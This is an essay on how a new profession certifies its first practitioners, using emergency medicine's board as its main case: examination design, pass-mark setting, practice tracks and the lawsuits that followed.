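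People first checked thermometers against their sense of hot and cold, but thermometers eventually became good enough to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm basin, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and people now trust the thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start with something imperfect because they have nothing better, then use what they learn to correct it. He compares it to his own glasses, whose fine scratches he can't see when he takes them off to inspect them, but can see when he wears them and looks in a mirror.

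We can reasonably accept a thermometer because it agrees with touch, and later trust it over touch. The two agree in nearly all the clear cases, such as ice and a boiling kettle. We rely on the thermometer instead of touch where one hand contradicts the other, and in those cases even people who trust their hands already have a reason to want another test.

In a new profession, people's reputations can serve as a rough first standard for an examination. The founder can design the examination so that the most respected practitioners usually pass and obvious beginners usually fail, then trust its results over reputation in the less obvious cases. This works only if she accepts that some respected practitioners will fail. If she treats every surprising result as a fault in the test and adjusts the test until the result disappears, the scores will only reproduce her original opinions.

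### Sorting fields by the check available

Iteration can make a field's judgements more consistent, but two astrologers can also learn to read the same birth chart in the same way. Thermometers had further support, because engineers and chemists later used them for work whose results other people could see. A founder therefore needs to know what kind of check her field allows. The table lists the checks, with the easiest for outsiders to read at the top.

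| Check | Examples | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Quick visible results | Car repair, spacecraft landings | Whether the thing works |
| Competition | Chess, running | Who won |
| Delayed or noisy results | Surgery, economic forecasting | Success rates over many cases |
| None | Moral philosophy, literary theory | Whether the members agree |

This table often works better for individual questions than for whole fields. A mechanic's repairs belong in the top row and his maintenance advice two rows below, so different parts of one profession may need different tests. Questions can also move up the table, as some in mathematics have now that software can check proofs.

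Competition is useful when novices cannot tell what good work looks like. Few spectators can judge whether a chess move is strong, but they can all see who wins. However, a contest only ranks its entrants, so the best player in a village may still be bad at chess. Winning may also depend on something other than expertise. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters, so a founder who chose her examiners by public debate would mostly select good debaters.

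Noisy results take much longer to interpret than most people expect. Suppose two surgeons treat similar patients, but 2% of one surgeon's patients die and 4% of the other's. After 50 operations each, there is still about a 39% chance that the better surgeon has had at least as many deaths as the worse one. After 500 each, the chance is about 4%. Many surgeons would need years to perform 500 operations of one type, and few patients can wait that long. In practice, surgeons also treat different kinds of patients. Huang notes that a top scientist may have a poor record because she works only on very difficult questions, and the same can happen to a surgeon who accepts patients others turn away.

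A profession with noisy results can train people for decades without finding out whether the training works. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was scientifically very doubtful. Patients often get better or worse for reasons that have nothing to do with their therapist, so no therapist or patient can tell from personal experience whether the training works, but a professional body that collected results from thousands of patients might be able to.

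In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann doubts that track records can often help novices. He argues that biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy are not predictive sciences as astrophysics is, and that even in physics and chemistry, predictions are often confirmed in a laboratory, where a novice could not follow the work. He may be too strict about biology, since anyone can see whether a new variety of wheat resists a disease. But he is probably right that most philosophers and many historians could not point to a result that anyone can check.

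Grundmann prefers to check for agreement among experts, which can be done everywhere. He accepts that a novice cannot start there, because she must already know who the experts are. He answers that she can start with the members of the scientific community, provided that the community selects them properly, with open competition and rewards for critical thinking. If she learns that it has stopped doing so, as in Soviet biology under Lysenko, she should withdraw her trust.

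### Agreement among astrologers

American judges decide which experts a jury may hear, but they are usually novices in the field themselves, so they have had to consider how much weight to give agreement among experts. Under a 1923 ruling, they asked whether an expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges could also ask whether anyone had tested the method, how often it went wrong, and whether it had passed peer review. Testing and error rates give a judge evidence beyond the profession's opinion, while peer review and general acceptance still rely on its members' judgment.

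*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), a US Supreme Court case, concerned the testimony of Dennis Carlson, a tyre-failure analyst. A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out and one of his passengers had died. Carlson looked at the tyre, felt it, and concluded that a defect was to blame. His method was to look for four kinds of physical sign that misuse leaves. If he found fewer than two, he ordinarily attributed the failure to a defect. He admitted that this tyre showed all four to a limited degree but judged none significant. Parts of the tread had also worn away completely.

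The trial judge did not question Carlson's qualifications, but he excluded the testimony because he found too little evidence that the method was reliable. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so, and that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, not only that of scientists. It added that general acceptance does not help to show that testimony is reliable where "the discipline itself lacks reliability", and gave astrology and necromancy as examples.

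The remark also applies to certificates. A board of astrologers could publish a syllabus, train its examiners until they all gave the same marks, and fail half the candidates. Its certificate would be good evidence that the holder knew astrology, but not that he could tell anyone's future. Successful teaching doesn't show that a field's practitioners can do what they claim either. Grundmann points out that astrology, phrenology and alchemy were all teachable, and that their pupils went on to teach others. Such a field can go through steps 5 and 6 of Goldman's argument without having completed steps 1 to 4.

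Astrology is easy for outsiders to check because they can compare its predictions with what happens. Nguyen's cognitive islands are fields without such a check, so a novice cannot tell whether one of them resembles astrology or is a sound discipline. The founder of such a field can still honestly certify that someone has read the literature and can argue in the accepted way, as long as she does not present this as proof of good judgement.

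### Questions for placing a field

Suppose somebody wants to certify home energy advisers, who tell householders which improvements will cut their heating bills. She could ask the following questions about their work, as could a founder in another field.

1. Can a customer say beforehand what a good result would be, and recognise it without another specialist's help? For energy advisers the answer is a lower heating bill. If customers cannot name any such result, the field belongs in the bottom two rows of the table.
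2. How soon does the result appear, and what else affects it? Bills take a winter to arrive, and a mild winter lowers everyone's. So the work has delayed and noisy results, although an adviser's claim that a window leaks air is one that a customer can check the same afternoon with a candle.
3. How often would an untrained person succeed? If almost any insulation lowers the bill, a satisfied customer is weak evidence of skill. Asking advisers to predict the size of the saving would be a harder test.
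4. Can several practitioners work on the same case without seeing one another's answers? If ten advisers inspect one house and predict its gas use, the founder gets a competition, and none of them can blame a difficult house.
5. If outsiders cannot read the results, does anyone whose results they can read rely on this field? Builders whose houses turn out warm and cheap to heat might be a reason to trust the advisers they hire.
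6. Will the practitioners agree in advance on a result that would show one of them to be incompetent? If they can't think of one, the founder should treat the field as having no check, however firmly its members agree with one another.

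## Choosing the first examiners and setting the first examination

Even with a check that outsiders can understand, such as a heating bill, a founder still needs people to write the questions, mark the answers and set the pass mark. Because no one yet holds the certificate, some founders have borrowed examiners from an older field, and some have examined one another. Others have let an outside authority choose the examiners, or have relied on people whom custom had long treated as masters of the subject.

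### Where founding examiners have come from

The first specialty board in the United States certified eye doctors. *A Comparison of Basic Science Items and Clinically Relevant Items* (Barker, 1987) dates it to 1916. Three national societies of eye specialists chose the board's members, who then examined their colleagues. Nobody had certified these first examiners, but the societies had known them for years. Patients could also check some of the examiners' work, because anyone can test whether a person reads an eye chart better after a cataract operation.

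The oldest universities got their examiners by custom. Masters at Bologna, Paris and Oxford were teaching, and admitting their students as new masters, long before any pope or emperor formally gave them the right. Popes and emperors later founded other universities by charter, and the old ones kept their standing because people had long treated them as universities. When Pope Nicholas IV confirmed in 1291 and 1292 that graduates of Bologna and Paris could teach anywhere, both schools had been producing teachers for about a century. Long custom is some evidence of competence, since students and employers kept coming back. It is poor evidence in medicine, because medical faculties taught the theory of the four humours for centuries and patients still came to their graduates. A new profession also has no long custom to rely on.

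Emperor Frederick II founded the University of Naples by decree in 1224 and decided who would teach there. But emperors usually know little law, so Frederick, like Congress with its criteria for certifiers, had to rely on experts. One of the jurists he brought in, Roffredo of Benevento, had trained at Bologna.

Sigmund Freud founded psychoanalysis, and his followers came to require that an experienced analyst analyse every new one. The Berlin training institute made this a regular part of its course in the early 1920s. Nobody had analysed Freud himself. He worked on his own dreams and memories in the late 1890s, and in November 1897 he told his friend Wilhelm Fliess that a true self-analysis was impossible. A field can survive an uncertified founder, as eye medicine did with several, but the results of therapy are noisy, so outsiders could not tell whether Freud had passed on a skill or his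 own mistakes. When Alfred Adler and Carl Jung broke with him, each led a school of his own, and patients had no test for choosing among the three.

Emergency medicine combined several of these methods, and the people who built its first examination left unusually full records of how they did it.

### Emergency medicine gets a board

American hospitals opened emergency rooms after the Second World War, often in the basement. According to *History*, a timeline from the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM), anyone from interns to dermatologists might run them. In the 1960s some doctors began leaving their practices to work in emergency departments. They formed the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) in 1968, and in 1970 the University of Cincinnati took on the first resident (trainee specialist) in emergency medicine.

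In late 1974 ACEP hired Michigan State University to develop a certifying examination, as Mitchell (1979) recounts in *Evaluation Through Television*. The founders did not incorporate ABEM, the board that would give the examination, until 1976. No one else had yet agreed that there was a specialty for it to certify, and the founders applied to ABMS for recognition.

The AMA's education council approved the application, according to ABEM, but ABMS turned it down. The vote was 100 to 5, according to ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine* (2018), which is based on an interview with ABEM's first executive director, Benson Munger. Before the vote, the founders had visited all 22 existing boards to make their case. One of the hardest questions they faced was how to guarantee that other specialties could still train their own residents in the emergency department. In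 his own account, Munger says the older specialties controlled the emergency departments of teaching hospitals and would not give them up.

Outsiders could therefore learn little from the vote about whether emergency doctors were competent. The voters knew a great deal about medicine, but they also had something to lose, and Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests applies to them as much as to drug companies.

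After the defeat, ABMS's executive director called a meeting in Chicago with the boards that had a stake in emergency care, and about 13 came. Several wanted emergency medicine to be part of the existing specialties. John Wiegenstein, one of ACEP's founders, asked each board how much time an emergency doctor should spend training in its specialty. The answers added up to 15 years according to ACEP Now and to more than 20 according to Munger. Both figures come from Munger's memory, so the exact total is uncertain, but either is several times the length of an ordinary residency. Munger recalls that nobody suggested a subspecialty again.

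Under a compromise called a conjoint board, ABEM would examine and certify like any other board, but representatives of older specialties would sit among its directors. ABEM lists five: internal medicine, surgery, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, and psychiatry and neurology. ABMS approved the arrangement in September 1979, and emergency medicine became the 23rd recognised specialty. Ten years later ABMS voted unanimously to make ABEM a primary board like the others, though the five specialties kept their seats until 2005.

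The compromise was partly a deal about territory, but it also brought in useful examiners. Most patients in an emergency department have conditions that some older specialty also treats. A heart specialist can tell whether an answer about heart attacks is right, and he did not learn this from the founders of emergency medicine, so he is something like Whitworth's third plate. He is less able to judge the new part of the job, such as looking after three very sick patients at once with little information about any of them. A borrowed examiner is therefore most useful where the new field overlaps with his own, which is also where the case for a separate field is weakest.

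### Who wrote and marked the first papers

Two teams built the examination. Lindenfeld (1979), in *A Comparison of Physician, Resident, and Student Performance*, reports that the emergency doctor Ronald Krome directed ACEP's team and Jack Maatsch directed the team from Michigan State's office of medical education research. The doctors contributed medical knowledge, and the university staff contributed expertise in test design.

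They began by asking what emergency doctors do, a step that testing specialists call a practice analysis. ACEP and a society of academic emergency doctors carried one out in 1975 and used it to draw up a list of the conditions that emergency departments commonly see. For the examination itself, ACEP's certification task force agreed on a six-page list of conditions and skills. Downing (1979), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Different Multiple-Choice Item Selection Strategies*, describes how they turned the list into a plan:

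1. About 100 task force members marked each entry as essential to test, important, unimportant, or something a candidate must know already and need not answer questions about.
2. Each member divided 100 points among 22 broad subjects. Heart and circulation problems came out with 13% of the examination and skin disorders with 1%.
3. Nearly 100 leading emergency doctors spent about a year writing a sheet on each condition, with its usual signs, its treatment and the mistakes that doctors commonly make with it.
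4. Five groups of doctors wrote questions from the sheets, after workshops in which the university staff taught them how. A second doctor reviewed each question, an ACEP committee checked the answer, and testing specialists edited the wording.

This procedure keeps the examination close to the work and stops one person's special interest from dominating it. But a practice analysis records what practitioners do, which may not be what they should do. It also relies on reports from people the founders selected, so the founders have to decide who counts as a practitioner before they can ask what practitioners need to know. ACEP's task force consisted of people who already believed in the specialty. The problem continued long after the founding. CORD's *Model of the Clinical Practice of Emergency Medicine*, from the field's residency directors, notes that the 1975 list went through four revisions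 and grew from 5 pages to 20 on expert opinion alone.

For the oral part, the teams wrote 12 simulated cases. The examiner played the patient, the nurse and anyone else the candidate wanted to speak to, and gave a test result only if the candidate ordered the test. Eight cases had one patient and lasted 15 minutes. The other four lasted 30 minutes and tested whether the candidate could manage three patients at once, the skill that borrowed examiners were least able to judge.

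Twenty-four emergency doctors served as the first oral examiners. None of them was certified, and the organisers tried to make up for this with training and precautions. The examiners practised for ten hours on example cases and videotapes. No examiner ran a case he had written or knew whether a candidate was a student or an experienced doctor. A second examiner independently rated about a quarter of the sessions, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Downing cites a study of an older board's oral examination in which the correlation was 0.50.

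ABEM gave its first written examination in February 1980, to 616 candidates by Barker's count. The multiple-choice questions that counted towards the result came from a collection that the field's founders, as members of ACEP, had finished in 1977, before directors from the older specialties joined the board. Candidates who passed went on to the oral examination in May.

### Comparing groups who ought to differ

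The founders tried out the questions on groups of people who should differ in competence, to see whether their scores differed. In October 1977 the organisers brought 94 people to a hotel in Lansing, Michigan, and tested each of them for about 22 hours.

The organisers chose the experienced doctors by reputation. The American College of Emergency Physicians asked its state branches to nominate members who gave "very competent health care" in emergency departments. The American Board of Emergency Medicine checked the nominees' records, which left 151 names, and the organisers drew 36 of these at random. Of the 36, 22 had completed a residency in emergency medicine and 14 qualified through five years of practice, a temporary route into the examination. The organisers drew another 36 from lists of second-year residents supplied by the country's 24 residency programmes. The last 22 were fourth-year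 medical students at Michigan State, who were paid volunteers and served as the beginners.

Lindenfeld analysed the written questions and simulated cases on two subjects, the heart and lungs, and injuries to bones. These are the average scores:

| Group | People | Written questions | Simulated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 36 | 108.8 | 69.8 |
| Second-year residents | 36 | 102.2 | 66.8 |
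| Fourth-year students | 22 | 81.9 | 41.2 |

The groups came out in the expected order on both parts, with the students far behind everyone else. The physicians beat the residents by 6.6 points on the written questions, which is unlikely to be luck, but by only 3 points on the simulated cases. Scores within each group varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points about three times in ten.

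Downing also used scores on the full set of multiple-choice questions to predict which group each person belonged to, leaving out the 14 doctors who had qualified by practice. The predictions were right for all 22 students and 31 of the 36 residents, but for only 14 of the 22 residency-trained physicians. The other eight were classed as residents. The examination therefore easily separated doctors with emergency training from students, but it was much less reliable for the distinction a certifying board needs, between somebody who is ready to practise alone and somebody who is nearly ready.

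The 14 doctors with five years of practice scored no better than the second-year residents. Perhaps five years in an emergency department taught them less than a residency would have, or perhaps the questions tested what residencies teach and missed what these doctors had learned on the job. Their peers had nominated them as very competent, so either that judgement or the examination was flawed, and we cannot tell which from the scores. The organisers already favoured the residency-trained doctors. They put more of them in the sample because they believed that group was "more clearly certifiable", and Downing left the practice group out for the same reason when he selected questions.

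A comparison of groups can also mislead when the groups differ in something besides competence. In its 1980 examination, ABEM included 80 unscored experimental questions on subjects such as biochemistry and physiology, which basic scientists had written for second-year medical students. Barker found that these questions separated residency-trained candidates from the rest better than the questions Downing had identified as most relevant to clinical work.

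The most likely explanation is that residency-trained candidates had left medical school more recently. Several studies that Barker reviews found that doctors gradually forget basic science. A measure can separate two groups without testing the relevant skill, just as shoe size would separate six-year-olds from ten-year-olds about as well as a reading test does.

This method works best for rejecting questions. If students do as well on a question as experienced doctors, it probably does not measure what the doctors have learned. After the field test, the organisers dropped 111 of their 372 ordinary multiple-choice questions and 34 of the 136 that came with a picture. The test is a useful check on the remaining questions, but passing it doesn't prove that they measure skill. A founder can get better evidence by grouping people according to results that outsiders can understand. The founder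 of the energy advisers' certificate, for example, could compare advisers whose predictions of gas use were close with advisers of the same age and schooling whose predictions were badly wrong.

### Where to put the pass mark

Even if the questions are good, the founder still has to decide how many a candidate must get right to pass, and a round number such as 70% won't work. Downing picked two sets of 91 questions from the emergency medicine collection, one of medium difficulty and one easy. The same 80 people averaged 60% on the first set and 90% on the second. Under a 70% rule, the average participant would have failed the first examination and easily passed the second.

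Older boards usually set the passing score after seeing the results, so that the lowest 15 to 20% of candidates failed. This works tolerably when a board knows that its candidates are much like last year's. In a new field nobody knows how good the candidates are, and the rule would pass at least 80% of them even if they were all incompetent. *An In-Training Assessment Examination* (1977) similarly rejects the method for a test of family medicine residents, because the residents had chosen to take the test and there was no guarantee that their average would mean anything.

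The emergency medicine examination was also meant to measure candidates against a fixed standard rather than against one another. ABEM's *Application and Examination Activity* (2025) reports that by the end of 1980, 67% of 1,496 attempts at the written part and 62% of 399 attempts at the oral part had succeeded. If both rates applied to the same people, about two in five would pass both parts at the first try. This is good evidence that ABEM was not a certificate mill, but it does not show that the board failed the right people.

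One way to find a fixed standard is to draw the line between a competent group and one that is not yet competent. In Lindenfeld's figures, the midpoint between the physicians and the residents on the written questions is 105.5. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 37% of the physicians would fall below that line and about 35% of the residents would rise above it. A line between the residents and the students, at about 94, would put only 17% of each group on the wrong side, but most second-year residents would then pass with more than a year of training left.

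Another method uses judges instead of groups. The testing specialist William Angoff described it in a 1971 textbook chapter and credited the idea to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent enough to deserve the certificate, then estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of these chances is the score the judge expects from the candidate, and the average of the judges' sums becomes the pass mark.

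Here is an invented example with three judges and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Judge B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Judge C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The average is (2.8 + 2.6 + 3.0) ÷ 3 = 2.8, so the pass mark is 2.8 out of 4. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate needs three right answers to pass.

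The method suits a new field because the judges don't need to know how good the actual candidates are. If every candidate is competent, they can all pass. The method also adjusts for the difficulty of the paper, because judges will give higher chances to easier questions. It exposes some mistakes too. If judge C had given a question 0.1 and the others had given it 0.8, the organisers could ask why, and might find that the question was ambiguous.

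The result is still rough. If the judges' average estimates are exactly right and answers to different questions are independent, a barely competent candidate has about a 65% chance of getting at least the three right answers needed to pass. More questions do not help him, because his expected score is the pass mark by design, and on a long examination he passes about half the time. They do help to sort other candidates. On a 200-question paper with a pass mark of 70%, a candidate who knows 80% of the material will almost always pass and one who knows 60% will almost always fail.

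### The error that all the judges share

The method's weak point in a new field is its judges, who are the founders or their friends. Suppose that all three judges have forgotten how hard the work was when they began, and each sets every chance 0.1 too high. Their totals become 3.2, 3.0 and 3.4, and the pass mark rises from 2.8 to 3.2. A candidate now needs all four answers right, and the barely competent candidate's chance of passing drops from 65% to 22%. The judges' totals are still 0.2 apart, so checking only how well they agree would not reveal the error.

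Adding judges does not help if the new ones make the same mistake. If a hundred judges all tend to set the pass mark 0.1 too high, their average will be very precise but still about 0.1 too high.

The founder can catch some of the judges' errors when real candidates sit the paper. If the judges gave a question a 0.9 chance of being answered correctly and half of a group of respected practitioners get it wrong, the judges probably misjudged its difficulty. She can also guard against the judges influencing one another. Mitchell, who worked on the emergency medicine field test, reports a follow-up experiment in which examiners who rated candidates in a group gave significantly different marks from those who rated alone. If the judges write down their estimates before discussing them, the founder can at least see how far apart they started.

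Comparing the judges' estimates with the scores will not reveal an error in the answer key. Suppose the approved answer to question 4 is out of date and all the judges believe it. A doctor who has read the latest research answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, misses question 3, and gives the better answer to question 4, which the examiners mark wrong. She scores 2 and fails. A second doctor gives the same answers, except that he gives the outdated one to question 4. He scores 3 and passes. The better doctor has failed because of what she knew, which is a small example of the backwards board in the regress argument.

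Excellent doctors can all make the same mistake. For years many of them gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress extra heartbeats, because they reasonably believed that extra heartbeats led to sudden death. In 1989 a large American trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Three cardiologists setting an examination question on the subject in 1980 might well have agreed on the wrong answer and on how many candidates would give it.

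Wider consultation helps correct some shared errors but not others. ABEM is replacing its oral examination in 2026, and ICENet's *More Human Less Machine* (2025) reports that over 4,300 people, including employers and members of the public, gave their views on the skills that emergency doctors need. The task force that weighted the first examination had about 100 members, all from inside the field. Patients can tell the board that doctors explain things badly, which doctors may have overlooked, but they can't tell it that a drug kills people, which took a trial that counted deaths to show.

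The Michigan State team went on to compare the examination with what doctors did at work. In *Predictive Validity of Medical Specialty Examinations* (1983), Maatsch, Huang and colleagues report that scores on the oral part predicted the quality of doctors' care. They also tried chart-stimulated recall, in which an examiner goes through the records of a doctor's recent patients and asks him to explain his decisions. This is better evidence than a gap between residents and students, because it starts from real patients. But if other emergency doctors decide what counts as good care, this check can also miss an error that the whole field shares. To catch it, the founder would have to follow the patients of doctors who passed and of doctors who failed, and compare how many died or had to come back.

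## Admitting existing practitioners and ending the exemption

Once a new board has an examination, its founder has to decide who may sit it. An established board normally admits only people who have finished an approved training programme. A new board cannot require this, because most people in the field began work before any programme existed. When ABEM first applied for recognition in 1976, the United States had only thirty residencies in emergency medicine, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Daniel v. American Board of Emergency Medicine* (2005). Thousands of doctors who had never attended one were already treating emergency patients.

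### Three ways to treat people already at work

The founder can certify everyone already in practice. Exempting existing practitioners from a new requirement is called grandfathering, after the laws that southern US states used around 1900 to excuse men from literacy tests for voting if their fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote. She can also open a practice track, a temporary route that lets people take the examination based on their experience. Or she can exempt nobody and send experienced practitioners back to train.

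The invented specialty from the regress argument illustrates the tradeoffs. It had 100 practitioners, 50 of them competent, and a board that passed 90% of the competent and 30% of the rest. If the founder certifies all 100, a patient can be 50% confident that a certified practitioner is competent, the same as without certification. If all 100 sit the examination, a patient can be 75% confident in one who passes. If the founder requires training and only five of the 100 have had any, she turns away at least 45 competent people, and most patients will never meet a certified practitioner.

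When legislators introduce a licence, they often let existing practitioners carry on, because refusing them a licence would put them out of work. In *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market Outcomes*, Han and Kleiner studied fifteen occupations that every US state licenses, over a period of 75 years. States exempted existing workers and made entry harder for newcomers. In the published version, Han and Kleiner report that licensing raised the wages of the grandfathered workers by almost 5%. They measured pay and employment but not the quality of the work, so their results don't show whether customers lose from the exemption.

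The gain helps explain why practitioners often campaign for a requirement they will not have to meet themselves. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that among occupations regulated before 1940, licensing came earlier in states with more practitioners, and where existing workers probably faced more competition.

Certification is voluntary, so a founder can fail an experienced practitioner without ending his career. This makes it realistic to offer a practice track, which admits doctors to the examination on experience alone, and many American medical boards have done so. *Use of Practice Tracks in the Medical Specialties* (Melanson, Sexton and Heller, 1996) reports a telephone survey of all 24 boards then in existence. Fourteen had once offered a practice track, eight said they never had, and two were unsure.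 The tracks lasted from three years to 27, the longest being in neurosurgery, with a median of 7.5. Every board had limited its track in some way, and none had reopened one after closing it. The boards were describing their own histories, sometimes from incomplete records, and the researchers worked in an emergency medicine residency, which had an interest in showing that its own specialty had behaved normally. The closing dates are probably more reliable, since they are easy to remember and awkward to invent.

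### Seven thousand hours

ABEM's practice track required 60 months and 7,000 hours of practising or teaching emergency medicine, or about 27 hours a week. Doctors had to have worked 2,800 of those hours within 24 consecutive months, which is the same weekly pace. This rule made little difference to doctors who had worked steadily for five years, but it excluded those who had built up their hours through occasional weekend shifts over fifteen years. Candidates also needed 50 hours of continuing education for each full year of practice after 1973. ABEM could count up to two years of a residency in another specialty towards the total.

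The practice track exempted doctors only from the residency. They still had to pass the same written and oral examinations as everyone else.

ABEM said from the start that the track would stay open for eight years after the first examination in 1980, and it closed on 30 June 1988. Under the 60-month rule, a doctor who started emergency work after mid-1983 could not finish in time unless the board gave credit for an earlier residency.

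ABEM received 1,977 applications in 1987, 2,915 in 1988 and 886 in 1989. By the end of 1988 it had received 14,901 applications, and about 7,070 candidates had passed the oral examination, the last step before the certificate. Some of the other applicants were still waiting to be examined, but many had failed. Over the nine years, 61% of attempts at the written part succeeded, and the rate fell from 72% in 1981 to 53% in 1988.

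Doctors who later sued ABEM alleged that 7,000 of the 8,000 people certified while the track was open had used it. They had a reason to exaggerate, but ABEM's totals are consistent with the 8,000, and so large a share is plausible because there were few residencies. If they are right, certified doctors whom ABEM had exempted from residency training soon outnumbered those who had completed it by seven to one.

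ABEM's published figures do not give separate pass rates for practice-track and residency-trained doctors for the years when the track was open. The first separate figures are from 1995, when 88% of the residency-trained doctors taking the written part for the first time passed. Of the other 496 candidates, 105, or 21%, passed. This is not the practice track's own pass rate, because the 496 also included residency-trained doctors who were retaking the examination after failing it, and people who have failed an examination tend to do badly on it whatever their training. The 1977 field test, in which the practice group scored like second-year residents, remains the cleaner comparison, but that group had only 14 doctors.

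The exempted doctors were slow to leave the field. In June 2019, 31 years after the track closed, 92.5% of the 38,052 doctors with a current certificate had done a residency, according to ABEM's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2019). That leaves about 2,850 who had not.

### The doctors who missed the deadline

ABEM had reasons to close the track besides its promise to do so. The number of residencies had grown, so new doctors could now get the training. According to the American Academy of Emergency Medicine (AAEM), a society that admits only board-certified doctors as full voting members, ABMS also made closing the track a condition of promoting ABEM from a conjoint board to a primary one. ABMS promoted ABEM in 1989.

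ABEM made one late exception. For several years, ending in June 1995, it let doctors certified in internal medicine take the examination without a residency in emergency medicine if they worked in teaching hospitals and were committed to teaching emergency care. AAEM puts their number at about 100. Melanson and colleagues note that this route closed on the day the first residents graduated from joint programmes in the two specialties, so it may have been a bridge to those programmes. Doctors with the same experience in small-town hospitals, who were not eligible, saw the route differently.

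One of AAEM's founders recalls that fewer than a hundred emergency doctors sent money when he first invited them to join a new society that would fight exploitative employers, but that thousands joined after he restricted voting membership to the board-certified. AAEM also received piles of hate mail and threats of lawsuits from doctors who had missed the 1988 deadline, including some who had qualified but never sent in the form. When he phoned doctors to ask why they had ignored his first letter, a common answer was that they would rather have a certificate and a bad employer than a good employer and no certificate.

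Gregory Daniel, a general surgeon working in emergency medicine in Buffalo, applied to ABEM in 1988. He had worked the required 7,000 hours, but in less than the required five years, so the board turned him down. The practice track closed before he reached five years. He sued in 1990. By 1994 another 175 doctors had joined him, and they asked to represent some 14,000 more. They accused ABEM, 28 hospitals and the association of residency directors of conspiring to keep certified doctors scarce and therefore expensive.

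The accusation was plausible, because hospitals that ran residencies gained cheap trainee labour and certified doctors gained higher pay. In 1997 the trial judge refused to throw out the case. In a later court filing about ABIM, the US Justice Department quoted the Supreme Court's warning that ethical standards can blend with private motives in a way "difficult even for market participants to discern".

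Six years later, in *Daniel v. American Bd. of Emergency Medicine* (2003), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York adopted a magistrate's finding that the doctors had no standing under antitrust law. Antitrust law exists to push prices down, and the plaintiffs were asking for the higher fees that certified doctors charged. They wanted to join the alleged cartel and share its profits, so a court could not expect them to break it up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in 2005 and added that it had no jurisdiction over the hospitals. Judge Katzmann dissented on standing.

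Kahale and colleagues write that the outcome legitimises the belief that a proficient emergency doctor needs a residency. But the courts had postponed the exchange of evidence on the merits and never reached it. After fifteen years of litigation, no judge had ruled on whether residency-trained doctors were better, or on whether ABEM should have closed the track when it did. A founder who hopes a court will settle such a question should expect it to decide the case on other grounds.

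### A board that kept the door open

Some doctors went to another certifier instead. The Board of Certification in Emergency Medicine started in 1987 and now belongs to the American Board of Physician Specialties (ABPS), the rival body whose certificates New York refused to treat as equivalent. ABPS has one route for doctors with an emergency residency and another for those with a fellowship of 12 or 24 months. Doctors can also qualify with a residency in family practice, internal medicine, paediatrics or general surgery, plus five years of full-time emergency work. All candidates submit reports on at least ten recent cases they led and take a 325-question written exam and an oral exam. The certificate lasts eight years.

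These requirements are fairly close to ABEM's in 1980, and in one way stricter, since ABEM's practice track did not require a completed residency in any specialty. Unlike that track, this route has no closing date. AAEM calls the board a loophole for people who chose to practise without formal training.

Its defenders say that hospitals still need these doctors. ABPS claims that more than 30% of the emergency workforce trained in primary care and has substantial emergency experience. In EP Monthly's *Opening Wide the Door to Non-Certified Docs is a Step in the Wrong Direction* (2014), Mark Reiter, then AAEM's president, counted about 38,000 certified or soon-to-be-certified doctors in a workforce of about 41,500, which leaves under 10% outside that group. The two figures come from different years and opposing sides, and neither side says how it decided who counts as an emergency doctor.

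Reiter argues mainly from fairness to patients and trainees. If doctors can learn the job unsupervised, he says, the 2,000 who enter emergency residencies every year are wasting their time. Doctors who went back for a second residency told him they were surprised by how much they hadn't known.

The replies under his article came mostly from rural areas. One family doctor in Iowa was medical director of his small hospital, its trauma centre and every ambulance service in his county. He described being the only doctor available in 2,500 square miles. He had scored in the 99th percentile on the emergency section of his family medicine re-examination, but when he asked the emergency board for osteopathic doctors to admit him, it said the pathway had closed. Another doctor had tried for fifteen years to recruit a certified partner and failed. But a third, who had retrained in emergency medicine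 at 47, thought every family doctor in an emergency department should do the same, because her first residency had hardly taught her to look after critically ill patients.

These stories are compatible, since an isolated hospital may be right to hire the Iowa doctor even if a board is right to doubt that the average person with the same record on paper is as good. But his score was evidence about him, and the closed track gave the board no way to use it.

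### Did family medicine exempt no one?

Family medicine founded its board seven years before emergency medicine, and it has a reputation for having been stricter. Puffer (2015), in *A Significant Number of Charter Diplomates*, says the founders decided in 1969 to grandfather nobody, so every family doctor, however experienced, had to pass the examination. Puffer worked for the board, but I have seen nothing that contradicts him on this.

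However, the founders did exempt some doctors from training. The AAFP Foundation's *A Timeline of Important Events in the History of the American Board of Family Medicine* lists two routes to the certificate from 1969, residency and practice. About 4,000 doctors applied for the first examination, in early 1970, and the board accepted about 2,000. It certified 1,690 that year. The practice route ended on 31 December 1980 according to the Foundation, but in 1978 according to the survey by Melanson and colleagues. Family medicine therefore had a practice track much like the one in emergency medicine. Its reputation for not grandfathering comes from using the word only for exemption from the examination.

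The board's main innovation was that its certificates expired. Every doctor had to recertify within seven years, which no American medical board had required before. An expiry date is a simple safeguard for a founder who has admitted people on the basis of experience. If her first examination was too easy, she can retest everyone who passed it, and by then she should have a better examination.

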